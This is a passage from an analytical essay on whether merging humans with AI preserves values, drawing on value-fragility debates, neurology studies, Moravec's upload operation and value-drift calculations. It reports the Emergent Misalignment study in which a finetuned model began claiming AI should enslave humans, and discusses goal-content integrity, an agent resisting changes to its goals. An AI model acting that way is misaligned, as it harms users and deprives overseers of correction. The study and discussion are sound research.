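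He made the choice in his right mind, so nobody imposed the change on him. But he chose it so that he could move, and there is no sign that he approved of what he would want while manic. A person can accept the cause of a change without endorsing the new goals that come with it. Similarly, if someone got an implant for her memory after being warned that it might alter her desires, her consent would not make the change in her desires a form of growth.

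### Is human value fragile?

How much an unendorsed change matters depends partly on how much of a good outcome a small loss can destroy. Yudkowsky thinks it can destroy nearly all of it. His argument begins with the complexity of value, which he defines in a wiki entry of that name, last edited by him in 2016. The idea is that an AI built to do the right thing without looking further at humans would need a large amount of data in its preferences. A short rule such as "maximise happiness" would not produce acceptable results.

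*Value is Fragile* makes the further claim that losing just one human value would ruin the future in some cases, though Yudkowsky accepts that many such losses would not. It illustrates this with minds that have almost everything humans care about but lack one item. One mind lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another wants the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third pursues real discoveries but puts no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy what it discovers. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this third mind is possible.

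Yudkowsky argues that even an intelligent mind would not notice the mistake, because it is a mistake only by the standard that the mind no longer has. In his view, human boredom is one particular mechanism that evolution happened to produce. A mind with other goals would explore while exploring was useful, then mostly repeat the best option it had found.

Grace's main objection is that these examples involve a component of value falling to zero, and imply little about smaller errors. She compares values to faces. A picture without a nose no longer looks like a normal face, but software that learns from photographs hardly ever leaves the nose out. In her view, forgetting boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down human values from memory. A system that learned from a lot of human data would more likely get every component slightly wrong, and she says she cannot think of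 a slight difference that would be an absolute disaster.

A small calculation shows why the size of the error matters. Suppose the original mind cares equally about pleasure and novelty, has 100 units of resources to divide between them, and finds an outcome worthless if either is missing. The square root of pleasure times novelty is a simple measure with these properties. Now suppose a later mind divides the resources according to its own changed weights, and the result is scored by the original mind's measure.

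| Units the later mind gives to novelty | Units it gives to pleasure | Worth by the original standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 49 |
| 25 | 75 | 43 |
| 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

Moving a fifth of the novelty budget to pleasure reduces the value by only 2 percent, while dropping novelty eliminates it. Yudkowsky and Grace could both accept the table, since he describes the bottom row and she describes the second. But the formula assumes that neither good can replace the other. If the original mind added the two together, none of these changes would reduce the value.

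A post on the forum LessWrong, *On the fragility of values*, supports Grace's side with a more general argument. Let U be a complete statement of what people value, and let W be some alien set of wants that can never contribute more than one unit. A mind that maximises U plus W will never give up more than one unit of U, because W can't add enough to make up for a larger loss. If one unit is a small amount, the resulting world is still good. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has fully specified them, and that the danger lies in defining them. One reader disputed even that danger, arguing that leaving something out of the definition need not mean losing it, since the modern world produces plenty of carbon dioxide without anyone trying to maximise it.

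The proof works only if the alien wants are bounded and the statement of U is right everywhere, including in situations that nobody has yet met. Ines's trouble with the concept of happiness concerned the second condition. The mind Yudkowsky imagines, which wants only the feeling of discovery, would be almost indistinguishable from a human scientist today, because the feeling and the discovery usually come together. That would change once technology could supply the feeling without the discovery. This seems a fair candidate for the small difference with terrible results that Grace could not think of, although she could reply that enough human training data would include people's strong objections to fake discoveries.

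Her objection is encouraging for merging at the start, but less so later. An accurate upload would begin with all of a person's values, including those the person could never have listed. An enhanced mind can also edit itself, however, and could delete some of them. For example, a mind that switched off boredom for an afternoon of repetitive work might not see much reason to switch it back on.

### Patients whose wants changed

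Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and motivation. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, relieve stiffness and slowness, but in some patients they also cause compulsive gambling, shopping, sex or eating, which doctors call impulse-control disorders. These patients still know who they are and remember their lives.

*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester, Potenza et al., 2010) is the largest cross-sectional study of the problem, with 3,090 patients. The researchers chose patients at random from scheduled clinic visits in the United States and Canada and interviewed them. The raters did not know which drugs each patient took. A drug manufacturer supported the study (NEJM Journal Watch, *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*). MDedge, a medical news service,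 reported the rates of these disorders from an earlier conference presentation.

| Disorder at the time of the study | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The odds of having at least one disorder were 2.72 times as high for patients on the drugs. A survey at a single moment cannot prove that the drugs were responsible, since doctors may prescribe them to different kinds of patients. Later studies make that explanation less likely. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found similar rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 percent with agonists and 6.9 percent without, and the problem became more frequent among users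 over two years. A French study followed 411 patients for an average of 3.3 years. Among the 260 who had no disorder at the start, 52 percent of users developed one, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment, according to MDedge, and the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped the drugs.

The dose pattern and the recoveries are good evidence that the drugs cause the change, but the drugs don't affect everyone equally. In a Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, those with compulsions were more likely to have had earlier impulse problems or an impulsive personality. The drugs may therefore strengthen existing wants more often than they create new ones. In terms of Ines's values, this would be a change of weights.

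It is also debatable whether a compulsion is a value. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it has kept his old standards but lost some control over his actions. Another man may come to think that gambling is a good way to spend his retirement. The studies count both men the same way, so their rates measure changes in motivation and are at most an upper limit on how often the drugs changed what patients endorsed.

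Frontotemporal dementia seems to change people more deeply. The current diagnostic criteria for its behavioural form include loss of sympathy or empathy, along with relatively spared memory. Patient records suggest that the change can be severe. *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (Madeleine Liljegren et al., 2015) reviewed the files of 2,397 patients at a clinic in San Francisco. It found criminal behaviour during the illness in 37 percent of the 171 patients with the behavioural form and 8 percent of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease.

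Bruce Miller and colleagues looked more directly at values in *Neuroanatomy of the Self* (2001). Of 72 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 7 had changed dramatically in things like their politics, religion or style of dress, and in 6 of the 7 the disease was worst in the right frontal lobe. The sample is small, and a conversion late in life is not always a symptom. A finding by Mario Mendez and colleagues in *Acquired Sociopathy and Frontotemporal Dementia* (2005) may matter more for merging. Patients who had committed assaults or made unwanted sexual advances could say that what they did was wrong, yet showed little concern for the consequences. They still knew what was moral, but that knowledge no longer influenced them much. An upload could likewise describe its original's values perfectly from memory and no longer be moved by them.

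Deep brain stimulation resembles the implants in merger forecasts more closely than any drug or disease does. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described a man in his late fifties who received electrodes for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music, but some months later he developed a passion for Johnny Cash, which disappeared whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down. He was delighted with his new passion, but it is hard to say whether it counts as personal growth.

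Researchers disagree about how often stimulation changes people. Catharine Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed Parkinson's patients and their caregivers a year after surgery. Six of 27 patients thought their own personality had changed, while 10 of 23 caregivers thought the patient's had. Either the patients could not see the change or the caregivers exaggerated it, and the interviews don't show which. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* and found very little first-hand evidence behind the many philosophical papers on the subject. Doctors also usually reduce a patient's dopamine drugs after the operation, which can alter mood and motivation on its own. The Dutch patient and the Johnny Cash fan show that an implant can change what someone wants, but nobody can yet say with confidence how common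 that is.

### How stable adult values normally are

Without illness or implants, most adults' values change slowly. *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Taciano Milfont and colleagues, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found high rank-order stability. For example, people who cared more than others about tradition at the start mostly still did at the end. This measure misses any shift shared by the whole population, and three years is short compared with the decades in Kurzweil's forecast.

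Newcomb, with Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen, returned to the Bennington women after about fifty years and reported in 1991 that most had kept the liberal outlook they acquired at college. They seem to have kept it partly because they chose husbands and friends who shared it. A mind that moved into a very different environment might not have such support for its values.

Anat Bardi and colleagues found in *The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change* (2009) that people who went through more life-changing events also changed their values more. When one value became more important to a person, compatible values tended to rise with it and competing ones to fall. Merger optimists can take the general stability of adult values as support for the early stages, when an enhanced person would still live a recognisably human life. The later stages would be a larger life change than anyone in these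 studies went through, and if values move together, a change to one may change others too.

Research on language models offers a limited analogy for that last possibility. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers did not disclose. The model learned to write insecure code, but in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of unrelated questions, it also produced things like harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this, so a narrow change to one habit had altered the model's behaviour in unrelated areas. The effect vanished when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The analogy is limited because a language model is not a person, further training is not a brain implant, and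 it is disputed whether such models have goals at all.

### Two separate questions

Sotala and Yampolskiy treat identity and values separately in practice. They ask whether an upload would be the same person as the original only in a footnote, where they say the question may not matter much for AGI risk. They point out that a population of uploads working to protect people against AGIs would be helpful even if the uploads were different individuals from the originals or were not conscious. The uploads would still have to want to protect people.

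The survey discusses changes in values at much greater length. An extension that shares the brain's basic architecture and integrates with it gradually might preserve a person's original values, whereas connecting the brain to very different programs could lead to what the engineer Kevin Warwick calls "cyborg values". The survey also describes how an attacker who seized the hardware running an upload could replace it with a mind loyal to the attacker. With enough stolen personal information, the replacement could impersonate the original. Friends who asked only whether this was still the same person might be fooled, and they would also be wrong about what it wanted.

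All four combinations of the two answers are possible, at least on the psychological and physical accounts of identity that most philosophers defend.

| | Same values | Different values |
|---|---|---|
| **Same person** | A Bennington graduate who holds the same political ideals at seventy as at twenty-two | A patient with frontotemporal dementia who remembers her family and no longer cares what happens to them |
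| **Different person** | An upload that is not the original individual but works, as she would have, to protect people | A mind loyal to an attacker that runs in an upload's place and passes for it |

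## What replacing a brain piece by piece preserves

Gradual replacement means swapping the parts of a working brain, one at a time, for artificial parts that do the same job. Merger optimists have good reason to like the idea, since a patient who stays awake throughout and notices no change has presumably not died, and presumably still wants what she wanted before. If any route from brain to computer keeps both the person and her values, it is probably this one. But the case for merging also depends on her becoming far more intelligent, and gradual replacement by itself does not achieve that.

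### Moravec's operation

In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) rules out easier ways for people to keep up with machines before proposing his imagined operation. Genetic engineering would still leave people with brains made of protein, whose neurons switch less than a thousand times a second. Moving a brain into a robot body would leave what he considers the biggest handicap, the brain's "limited and fixed intelligence". He wants a process that gives a person all the advantages of the machines "without loss of personal identity", but he does not list keeping the person's values as a separate requirement.

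A robot surgeon numbs and opens the skull of a patient who is awake, then rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain. A cable connects the hand to a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program yet. The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue, mapping its chemistry in three dimensions and recording the pulses between its neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements, and a thorough understanding of how human brains are organised, to write a program that models this top layer.

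The computer then runs the program alongside the living tissue, on the same inputs. A screen highlights any difference between their outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the match is "nearly perfect". The patient then tests the simulation by holding down a button, which makes electrodes override the tissue and send the simulation's output to the rest of her brain. She can press and release the button as often as she likes, and she should feel no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The old tissue still reacts to its inputs, but nothing depends on it any more, so the surgeon cuts it out and sucks it away.

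The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. Each new simulation exchanges signals with the earlier ones and with the remaining brain tissue. Eventually the skull is empty, and the patient has not even lost her train of thought. The surgeon lifts out its hand, and her abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, she opens her eyes in a new body of her choice.

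Nobody can do any of this. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, called the procedure a neat idea with complications that "boggle the mind". But it has a strength as a thought experiment: the original tissue keeps working while the surgeon tunes its replacement, so the surgeon can compare the two and correct the replacement before destroying the original.

The button is a weaker safeguard. It would reveal blurred vision or trouble finding a word, but the patient uses few of her values on an operating table. If a simulated layer made her a little less patient with her elderly mother, she might not notice until her mother next telephoned, when the tissue would already be gone. The comparison on the screen has a similar limit, because it covers only the signals that reach the tissue during surgery. A faithful part would also have to learn as the old tissue would have learned.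 Otherwise it could match perfectly during surgery and still lead her to revise her goals differently over the next ten years.

### Why the patient probably survives

In Chalmers's version, tiny devices each attach to a single neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it. To argue that the patient survives, he uses a simpler case in which surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain every month with a silicon circuit that works exactly the same way. After 100 months, none of the biological brain remains.

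Dave is surely still Dave after the first month, and each later operation also leaves him the same person. The wholly artificial Dave of the hundredth month is therefore the original Dave.

Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to name a month in which Dave dies. Chalmers makes that harder by shrinking the steps until each operation replaces a single neuron. The critic would then have to claim that losing one neuron can kill a person, although neurons die in everybody's brain all the time. The critic could instead say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly fades away. Chalmers finds this hard to accept because it raises the question of whether the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us too.

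Chalmers adds an argument from consciousness. If Dave is awake throughout the gradual replacement of his brain, and no step interrupts his experience, a single stream of consciousness runs from the first month to the last. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to say that the same person continues. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and says he would happily undergo it if the alternative were to remain in an increasingly slow biological body. He is much less sure that a person would survive having their brain scanned and destroyed in one go. Philosophers who identify a person with a living organism would disagree with him about both procedures.

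Suppose Chalmers is right that Dave remains the same person throughout. The same argument shows that Dave keeps his values if they are exactly the same at every step, but not if they are only nearly the same. Each month's Dave could have nearly the same values as the last and the final Dave could still have very different ones, just as a hundred strips of colour can go from red to yellow with each strip indistinguishable from its neighbours.

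The version about values depends on Chalmers's assumption that each new part "will perfectly emulate the component it replaces". Given that assumption, the artificial Dave responds to every argument, temptation and plea for help exactly as the old one would have. He keeps his values because the new parts match the old ones, not because the replacement is gradual. A perfect copy made in a single afternoon would have the same values, whether or not it was Dave. The gradual steps are a reason to think that Dave himself survives.

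Chalmers considers enhancing an upload until it has a "wholly different cognitive architecture". He thinks the person could survive this if the components were changed one at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. He may well be right, but the reason to expect the same values was that each new part would behave like the one it replaced, and his standard no longer requires this.

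### What happens after the operation

Replacing a part of the brain with one that behaves exactly the same does not make a person more intelligent. After 100 months of surgery, Dave is as forgetful as he was at the start and no better at arithmetic. He may be easier to repair and copy, but the first premise of the merger argument is that humans will become the most capable minds or part of them, and faithful replacement has not brought him any closer to that.

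Moravec moves on to enhancement as soon as his patient has her new body. Her computer has a speed control, which the surgeon had set to "slow" so that the simulations would match the old brain's speed. She turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. She can research the pros and cons of catching a dropped object while it is still falling, or read a whole book on etiquette in the middle of an awkward social situation.

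Moravec suggests that boredom might incapacitate her at a thousand times the speed, so one of her first changes to her own program will be to delay boredom beyond what even the most extreme intellectuals manage today. She will also need more short-term memory for her longer trains of thought, and more long-term memory because she will experience a month as roughly a century. He writes that "your new abilities will dictate changes in your personality", and he calls these only the first of many.

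Copies of the same person could later merge their memories, and so could different people, who would share skills, attitudes and personalities as well as facts. Moravec thinks the incentive to replace one's own talents with other people's better ones will be "overwhelming", and that in the long run the patient will remember mostly other people's experiences. He would also upload dolphins, elephants and whales, and add their motivations to human culture. By this stage, he says, ideas of life, death and identity will have lost their present meaning, although he designed the operation to avoid the loss of personal identity.

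Moravec doesn't seem troubled by any of this, and each change is a reasonable response to the one before. But Yudkowsky used boredom as his example of a human value whose loss could ruin the future, while Moravec treats it as a mechanism that stops people wasting time and that the patient can adjust. Both could be right, because the same mechanism may limit how long she can concentrate and help determine what she finds worth doing. In that case, she can't improve the first without affecting the second.

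This creates a dilemma for the third premise, that whatever is the same person as a human has human values. If the new parts match the old ones, the premise is true of the patient, but she is no more capable than before. If she then enhances herself, she may become one of the most capable minds, but she loses the match that guaranteed her values. She may still keep them, but anyone who expects her to would need a reason other than the success of the operation.

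Speeding up a mind is the most promising way to make it more capable while preserving how it works. Each part would do exactly what it did before, only faster, so the mind would pass any part-by-part comparison with the original. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI that merely thought twice as fast as a human could beat one at any intellectual task with a time limit. They also suggest uploading a research team and running it at high speed to give it more time to work on AI safety.

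But a person with a faster mind would also live differently. At a thousand times normal speed, ten minutes of conversation with an unenhanced friend would feel like about a week, and one year would contain a thousand years of experience. No study has followed human values for nearly that long. A few months of work by a fast research team might be a reasonable risk. A permanent speedup would expose the patient's old values to conditions no human has ever experienced, and Moravec expected her to start editing her mind almost at once.

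Surgeons might also be able to enhance some parts of the brain without changing the parts that matter for values. They could give Dave a better memory for faces without affecting his conscience. Small changes like this seem plausible, but some patients with Parkinson's disease became gamblers after doctors gave them dopamine agonists to relieve stiffness. Surgeons would have to know a great deal about how the brain produces values before they could promise not to change them.

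### Gandhi and the pills

A merger optimist could accept all this and still argue that a patient who cares about her values will refuse any enhancement that would damage them. Writers on AI call this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, because it would do less to achieve its present goals if it had different ones.

Yudkowsky and colleagues give the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill, he will probably refuse it, because he can see that people would die. They infer that most goals should be stable in a mind that can modify itself, provided it can correctly predict the effects of its modifications. They were writing about AI, and they add that such a mind might have to make a million consecutive changes to its own code without a disaster. Even if each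 change had only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent.

People are far from meeting the condition. Gandhi knows what his pill does, but a woman choosing a memory implant may have no idea how it will affect her patience or her loyalties. Better science could help people predict such effects, but in a later version of the story, even understanding each pill perfectly does not protect Gandhi.

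In Scott Alexander's version, from *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi refuses the murder pill even for a million dollars. He is then offered the same money to take a pill that makes him only one percent less reluctant to murder. With 99 percent of his reluctance, he would still be a pacifist, and he could give the million to charity and perhaps save lives. So he takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

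Perhaps the original Gandhi, after thinking it over, would take five pills and stop at 95 percent. But a Gandhi with 95 percent of the original reluctance to murder decides about the sixth, and he cares a little less about pacifism. He does not want to become a murderer either, but 90 percent sounds fine to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is five percent more murderous than himself, they go on taking pills until the last one is killing people.

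Each Gandhi in this story understands what the next pill will do, takes it freely, and approves of the Gandhi he will become, yet the first would have been horrified by the last. Approval at every step therefore does not prove that values were preserved. A person who accepts an upgrade every year is in a similar position, because last year's upgrade has already changed the person who consents to this year's.

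If Gandhi foresaw the whole series, he could treat the first pill as the start of a slow dose of the murder pill and refuse it. Alexander thinks it would be odd to turn down an almost free million dollars, and he proposes a fence instead. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could hand the things he valued most to a friend, who would have orders to destroy them after a sixth pill. The line at five is arbitrary, but it holds if he commits to it while he still has his original values. Parfit's young Russian did much the same when he gave his wife the power to refuse his later request.

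### How small changes add up

Small steps can add up to a large loss of values. Suppose that Dave starts with 100 values, and that each of 100 upgrades preserves 99 percent of the values he has at the time and loses the rest at random. No single upgrade would alarm anyone, but at the end he would have about 37 of his original values, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. Spreading the same change over 200 upgrades that each preserve 99.5 percent would still leave him with about 37.

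This calculation applies to changes that affect the whole mind, such as editing boredom. It doesn't fit Moravec's operation, because the surgeon replaces each part only once. If every artificial part did 99 percent of what the original tissue had done, and the small faults did not make one another worse, the finished mind would be about 99 percent faithful however many parts it had. Small flaws are therefore more dangerous in the long series of upgrades after the operation than in the operation itself.

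The second calculation allows for changes in both directions. Suppose a point on a line represents how much weight Dave gives to honesty, and each upgrade moves the point by a random error of typical size 1, independent of the others. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the point's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of upgrades and is about 10 after 100 upgrades.

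If, before each new upgrade, someone measures how far Dave has moved from his starting point and removes a tenth of that deviation, the distance soon levels off. This happens when the correction removes as much spread as each new error adds. The average squared distance v then satisfies v = 0.81v + 1, so v is about 5.3 and the typical distance is about 2.3. The table shows both calculations.

| Upgrades | Original values left, out of 100 | Typical deviation without correction | Typical deviation with a tenth corrected each time |
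|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 78 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 61 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 37 | 10.0 | 2.3 |

Smaller steps help in the second calculation because more of the errors cancel. But without any correction, Dave would have to divide every upgrade into nineteen steps, each with an error one-nineteenth as large, to reduce his final deviation from 10 to 2.3. His deviation would still grow if he kept upgrading, whereas with the correction it would stay at 2.3.

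The correction also has to bring Dave back toward the original Dave. If someone compared him only with how he was before the latest upgrade, and reversed a tenth of that change each time, the deviation after 100 upgrades would still be about 9. Gandhi has the same problem, because he judges each pill by how far it would move him from his current values.

Errors might also all push in the same direction, for example if every upgrade came from a company that profited from making its customers more compliant. Then 100 uncorrected upgrades would move Dave 100 units from where he started. Removing a tenth of the deviation each time would keep him within about 10 units, which is much better but still a large change.

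Both calculations treat every change as a loss, so a correction this mechanical would undo growth along with value drift. A sensible version would reverse only the changes that the original Dave would reject on reflection. It would also require a way to measure his values and a reliable record of what they had been. In Moravec's operation, the living tissue provides that record, and the surgeon destroys it layer by layer. Moravec mentions storing copies of the mind on tape as insurance against accidents, but he doesn't suggest using them to check whether the running mind still wants the same things.

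### How much of the mind is still a brain

A person could also keep her brain and add machinery to it. The brain would remain a link to her original values, but it might soon be a very small part of the whole. In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicts machines with godlike intelligence, which he calls artilects, and a political conflict over whether to build them. The Cyborgs, one of the camps, want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains "bit by bit". Their opponents, the Terrans, see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, because engineered matter could add so much processing power to a human brain.

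De Garis estimates that a brain processes about 10^16 bits per second. He thinks a handheld object that stored one bit on every atom could process about 10^40. If someone connected such a device to her brain, her brain would do only about one part in a trillion trillion of the processing. De Garis told Bruno Bayley, in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, that even a grain of sand engineered in this way would outdo a human brain. These are theoretical limits, and ordinary chips are far below them. But Kurzweil's yearly doublings would make the brain's share tiny within a couple of decades, even without reaching those limits.

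Sotala and Yampolskiy take the argument from de Garis, who concludes that merging would be pointless because the result would hardly differ from a pure machine. More surprisingly, they find the same reasoning in Kurzweil. Hawking had suggested that people connect their brains to computers so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) supports the connection but says it would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of additional decades. Crediting Moravec, he expects a hybrid brain to end up "99.999…% nonbiological", with a "pretty trivial" biological part.

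He does not think this makes the hybrid any less human, because all of its intelligence would ultimately derive from human intelligence. This argument from descent would apply equally to a machine with no brain attached. He also writes that people can shape this future to reflect human values, "if only we could achieve a consensus on what those are". If people have to do the shaping, connecting their brains to the machines is evidently not enough to pass on their values.

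Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the force of the argument depends on how someone extends the brain. They are more hopeful about extensions built like the brain itself than about connections to very different programs. Their reply is a good one, because a part's size is a poor guide to its influence. The hypothalamus is about the size of an almond, yet it helps direct the whole brain toward finding food and water. Similarly, a small biological part could keep setting the goals of a vast artificial one if the artificial part took its goals from it. This would be harder if the artificial part arrived with its own goals, or if the brain could learn about its options only from summaries the artificial part wrote.

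An extension that started out blank and learned from the brain around it would be safer. The brain could teach the first one directly, but later ones would soon be learning mostly from earlier artificial parts and could pick up their mistakes. The brain would be worth keeping to check the additions against, as Moravec's operation used the living tissue, but only if the rest of the mind still accepted its corrections.

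## Whether descendants inherit values

Supporters of merging with AI can argue that future machines will be our children, even if they won't be us. This version of the argument doesn't depend on any theory of personal identity, since nobody expects a child to be the same person as her mother. But its supporters still have to explain why the machines would inherit human values.

### Children of the mind

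Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, treats intelligent machines as humanity's descendants because they inherit its culture. People, he says, have a biological heredity that passes through DNA and a cultural one that passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines. Culture changes much faster, and he thinks it is already by far the larger part of us, measured as information. A fully intelligent robot would let culture continue without human bodies. Machines are already "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", he writes, so people can think of them as "the children of our minds".

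But earlier in the same essay, he predicts that robots will make more and more decisions without people and will "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own". He doesn't explain how robots with purposes of their own would continue to share human goals.

In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile, Moravec says that robots' goals will at first imitate ours because people will program them. He then imagines a company that goes out of business and leaves its robot research station in space unsupervised. The machines compete for materials and sunlight, evolve very quickly, and eventually want to use the Earth. He doesn't think humanity would last long after that, but he still calls the robots "a continuation of us" and compares their arrival to a new generation of children. He expects them to be interested in us as their past, but biologists are interested in the first living cells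 in the same way, and that gives them no reason to keep the world suitable for those cells.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, took up Moravec's phrase. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) answers the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He expects people to turn themselves into machines by replacing every part of their bodies and brains, so he sees little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

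Minsky is more careful in the rest of the essay than in that line. He asks what our mind-children should know, how many of them people should make, and "who should decide their attributes". Nobody would have to decide those attributes if descent determined them. He also says our job is to make sure the long work of evolution does not end in "meaningless waste", so he evidently thinks it could.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected the comparison in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in 2000. He thought a robot's existence would probably not be like a human one in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". Joy asserts this more than he argues for it, and in one sense he is wrong, because people would have made the robots whatever they turned out to be like. Minsky's comparison is based on origin,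 while Joy's objection is about resemblance. In human families the two nearly always go together, which is why the word "children" sounds reassuring.

### How values pass from parent to child

The most important thing human children inherit is a human brain, which is easy to overlook because they all get one. It makes a baby hungry, afraid of being abandoned and attached to the people who look after her. Later it makes her want friends and feel sorry for someone in pain. Families who disagree about God and taxes will still raise children with these same wants and feelings.

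Genes also affect the things families disagree about. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) pooled data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins and found that genes account for part of the variation in political attitudes. But twin studies measure only what makes people differ, not the much larger inheritance that everyone shares, all of which a machine might lack.

Upbringing works on human brains and probably would not work the same way on a different kind of brain. Moravec describes a robot with a "pleasure" program and a "pain" program, which make it more or less likely to repeat what it has just done. Its owner trains it by saying "good" or "bad". Suppose a girl and this robot have each knocked over a toddler, and an adult scolds them both. The girl may notice that the toddler is crying and feel bad about it. The robot has learned only that knocking over toddlers leads to the word "bad", and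 it might avoid the word just as well by knocking them over when nobody is around to scold it. Designers could add a program that responds to the toddler's distress, but then the robot's concern for toddlers would come from its designers and not from its upbringing.

Culture would pass to machines most easily. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, much as Moravec expected culture to move into machines. But learning what people value is different from valuing it, as the patients with frontotemporal dementia showed. Human writing also includes plenty of cruelty and fraud, and a learner needs some preference of its own to adopt one part rather than another. Moravec is content to store our biological heritage "in libraries at least", but most people's preference for kindness may start in that heritage.

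| | Human child | Unedited upload | Heavily edited upload | Machine designed from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared brain design** | Yes | Yes | Only in the parts nobody has changed | Only if designers copy it |
| **Upbringing** | Yes | Yes, through the original's childhood | Later edits may undo it | Some training, with effects that depend on the design |
| **Culture** | Yes | Yes | Yes, as knowledge | Yes, as knowledge |

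An unedited upload preserves values better than a child does, because it starts with all of one adult's values, while a child grows up to disagree with her parents about many things. Many of the women in the Bennington College study dropped their parents' politics despite having inherited their genes and been raised by them, but they did not stop wanting friends or fearing pain. Children seem to inherit such basic wants very reliably, and ideals much less so.

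Somebody has to decide even the basic wants of a designed machine, and people would directly do so only for the first generation. In *After Life*, Moravec expects our descendants to design "their yet smarter progeny". Those progeny would have human values only if their designers wanted to pass those values on and knew how.

### Natural selection and the people it produced

Natural selection is a test case for whether a process that shapes minds gives them its own aims. Over billions of years it has kept the genes that left the most copies, so its goal, if it had one, would be reproduction. Humans are the only products of natural selection that understand this. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks. Hardly anyone does, because most people have no great desire for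 reproductive success as such.

People want sex, affection and children to bring up, all of which used to lead to reproduction fairly reliably. When contraception separated sex from pregnancy, people kept having sex but often avoided pregnancy. Learning about evolution did not make them feel they had been pursuing the wrong thing. Similarly, a machine selected for useful behaviour might want something that merely coincided with that behaviour at the time, and might keep wanting it after circumstances changed.

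The obvious objection is that natural selection has no goals that humans could have failed to inherit. Human parents do have goals, and their children turn out to share most of the basic ones. Unlike selection, human designers can also look ahead, examine what they have made and correct it. Minsky makes this contrast himself when he writes of a new "unnatural selection" that can use explicit plans and goals.

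The objection is right about parents, but it applies less well to designed machines. A machine that people train by rewarding its behaviour is more like an organism under selection than a child who inherits its mother's brain design. Dog breeding also shows that foresight is not enough to pass on values. Shepherds bred the border collie deliberately, but it did not inherit their goals. It likes to stare at moving animals and chase them into a group, and without sheep it may try to herd cyclists. Optimists can fairly point out that breeders also produced animals that are strongly attached to people. However, this took thousands of years, with an animal that was already sociable and never became cleverer than its breeders.

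### Which uploads get copied

A copy of a person's mind can have exactly the values of the original, so uploads look like the best case for inheritance. Even if every copy is perfect, the values of the population can change, because some people will make more copies than others.

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson supposes that engineers learn to emulate brains before they can write software of human intelligence from scratch, so human minds are still worth hiring. An uploaded contract lawyer considers making a copy of herself. The copy would need a loan to buy the hardware it runs on, and would have to live on what was left of its wages after repayments. If she thinks such a life would be worth living, she may make the copy, and the copy may do the same. Copying continues until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept.

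Lawyers who want more from life can refuse to copy themselves, but they can't stop wages from falling. Many lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of one woman. Hanson expects the same to happen across the economy, so that the dominant values would soon be those of the few original uploads "with the most extreme values", who were willing to work for the least.

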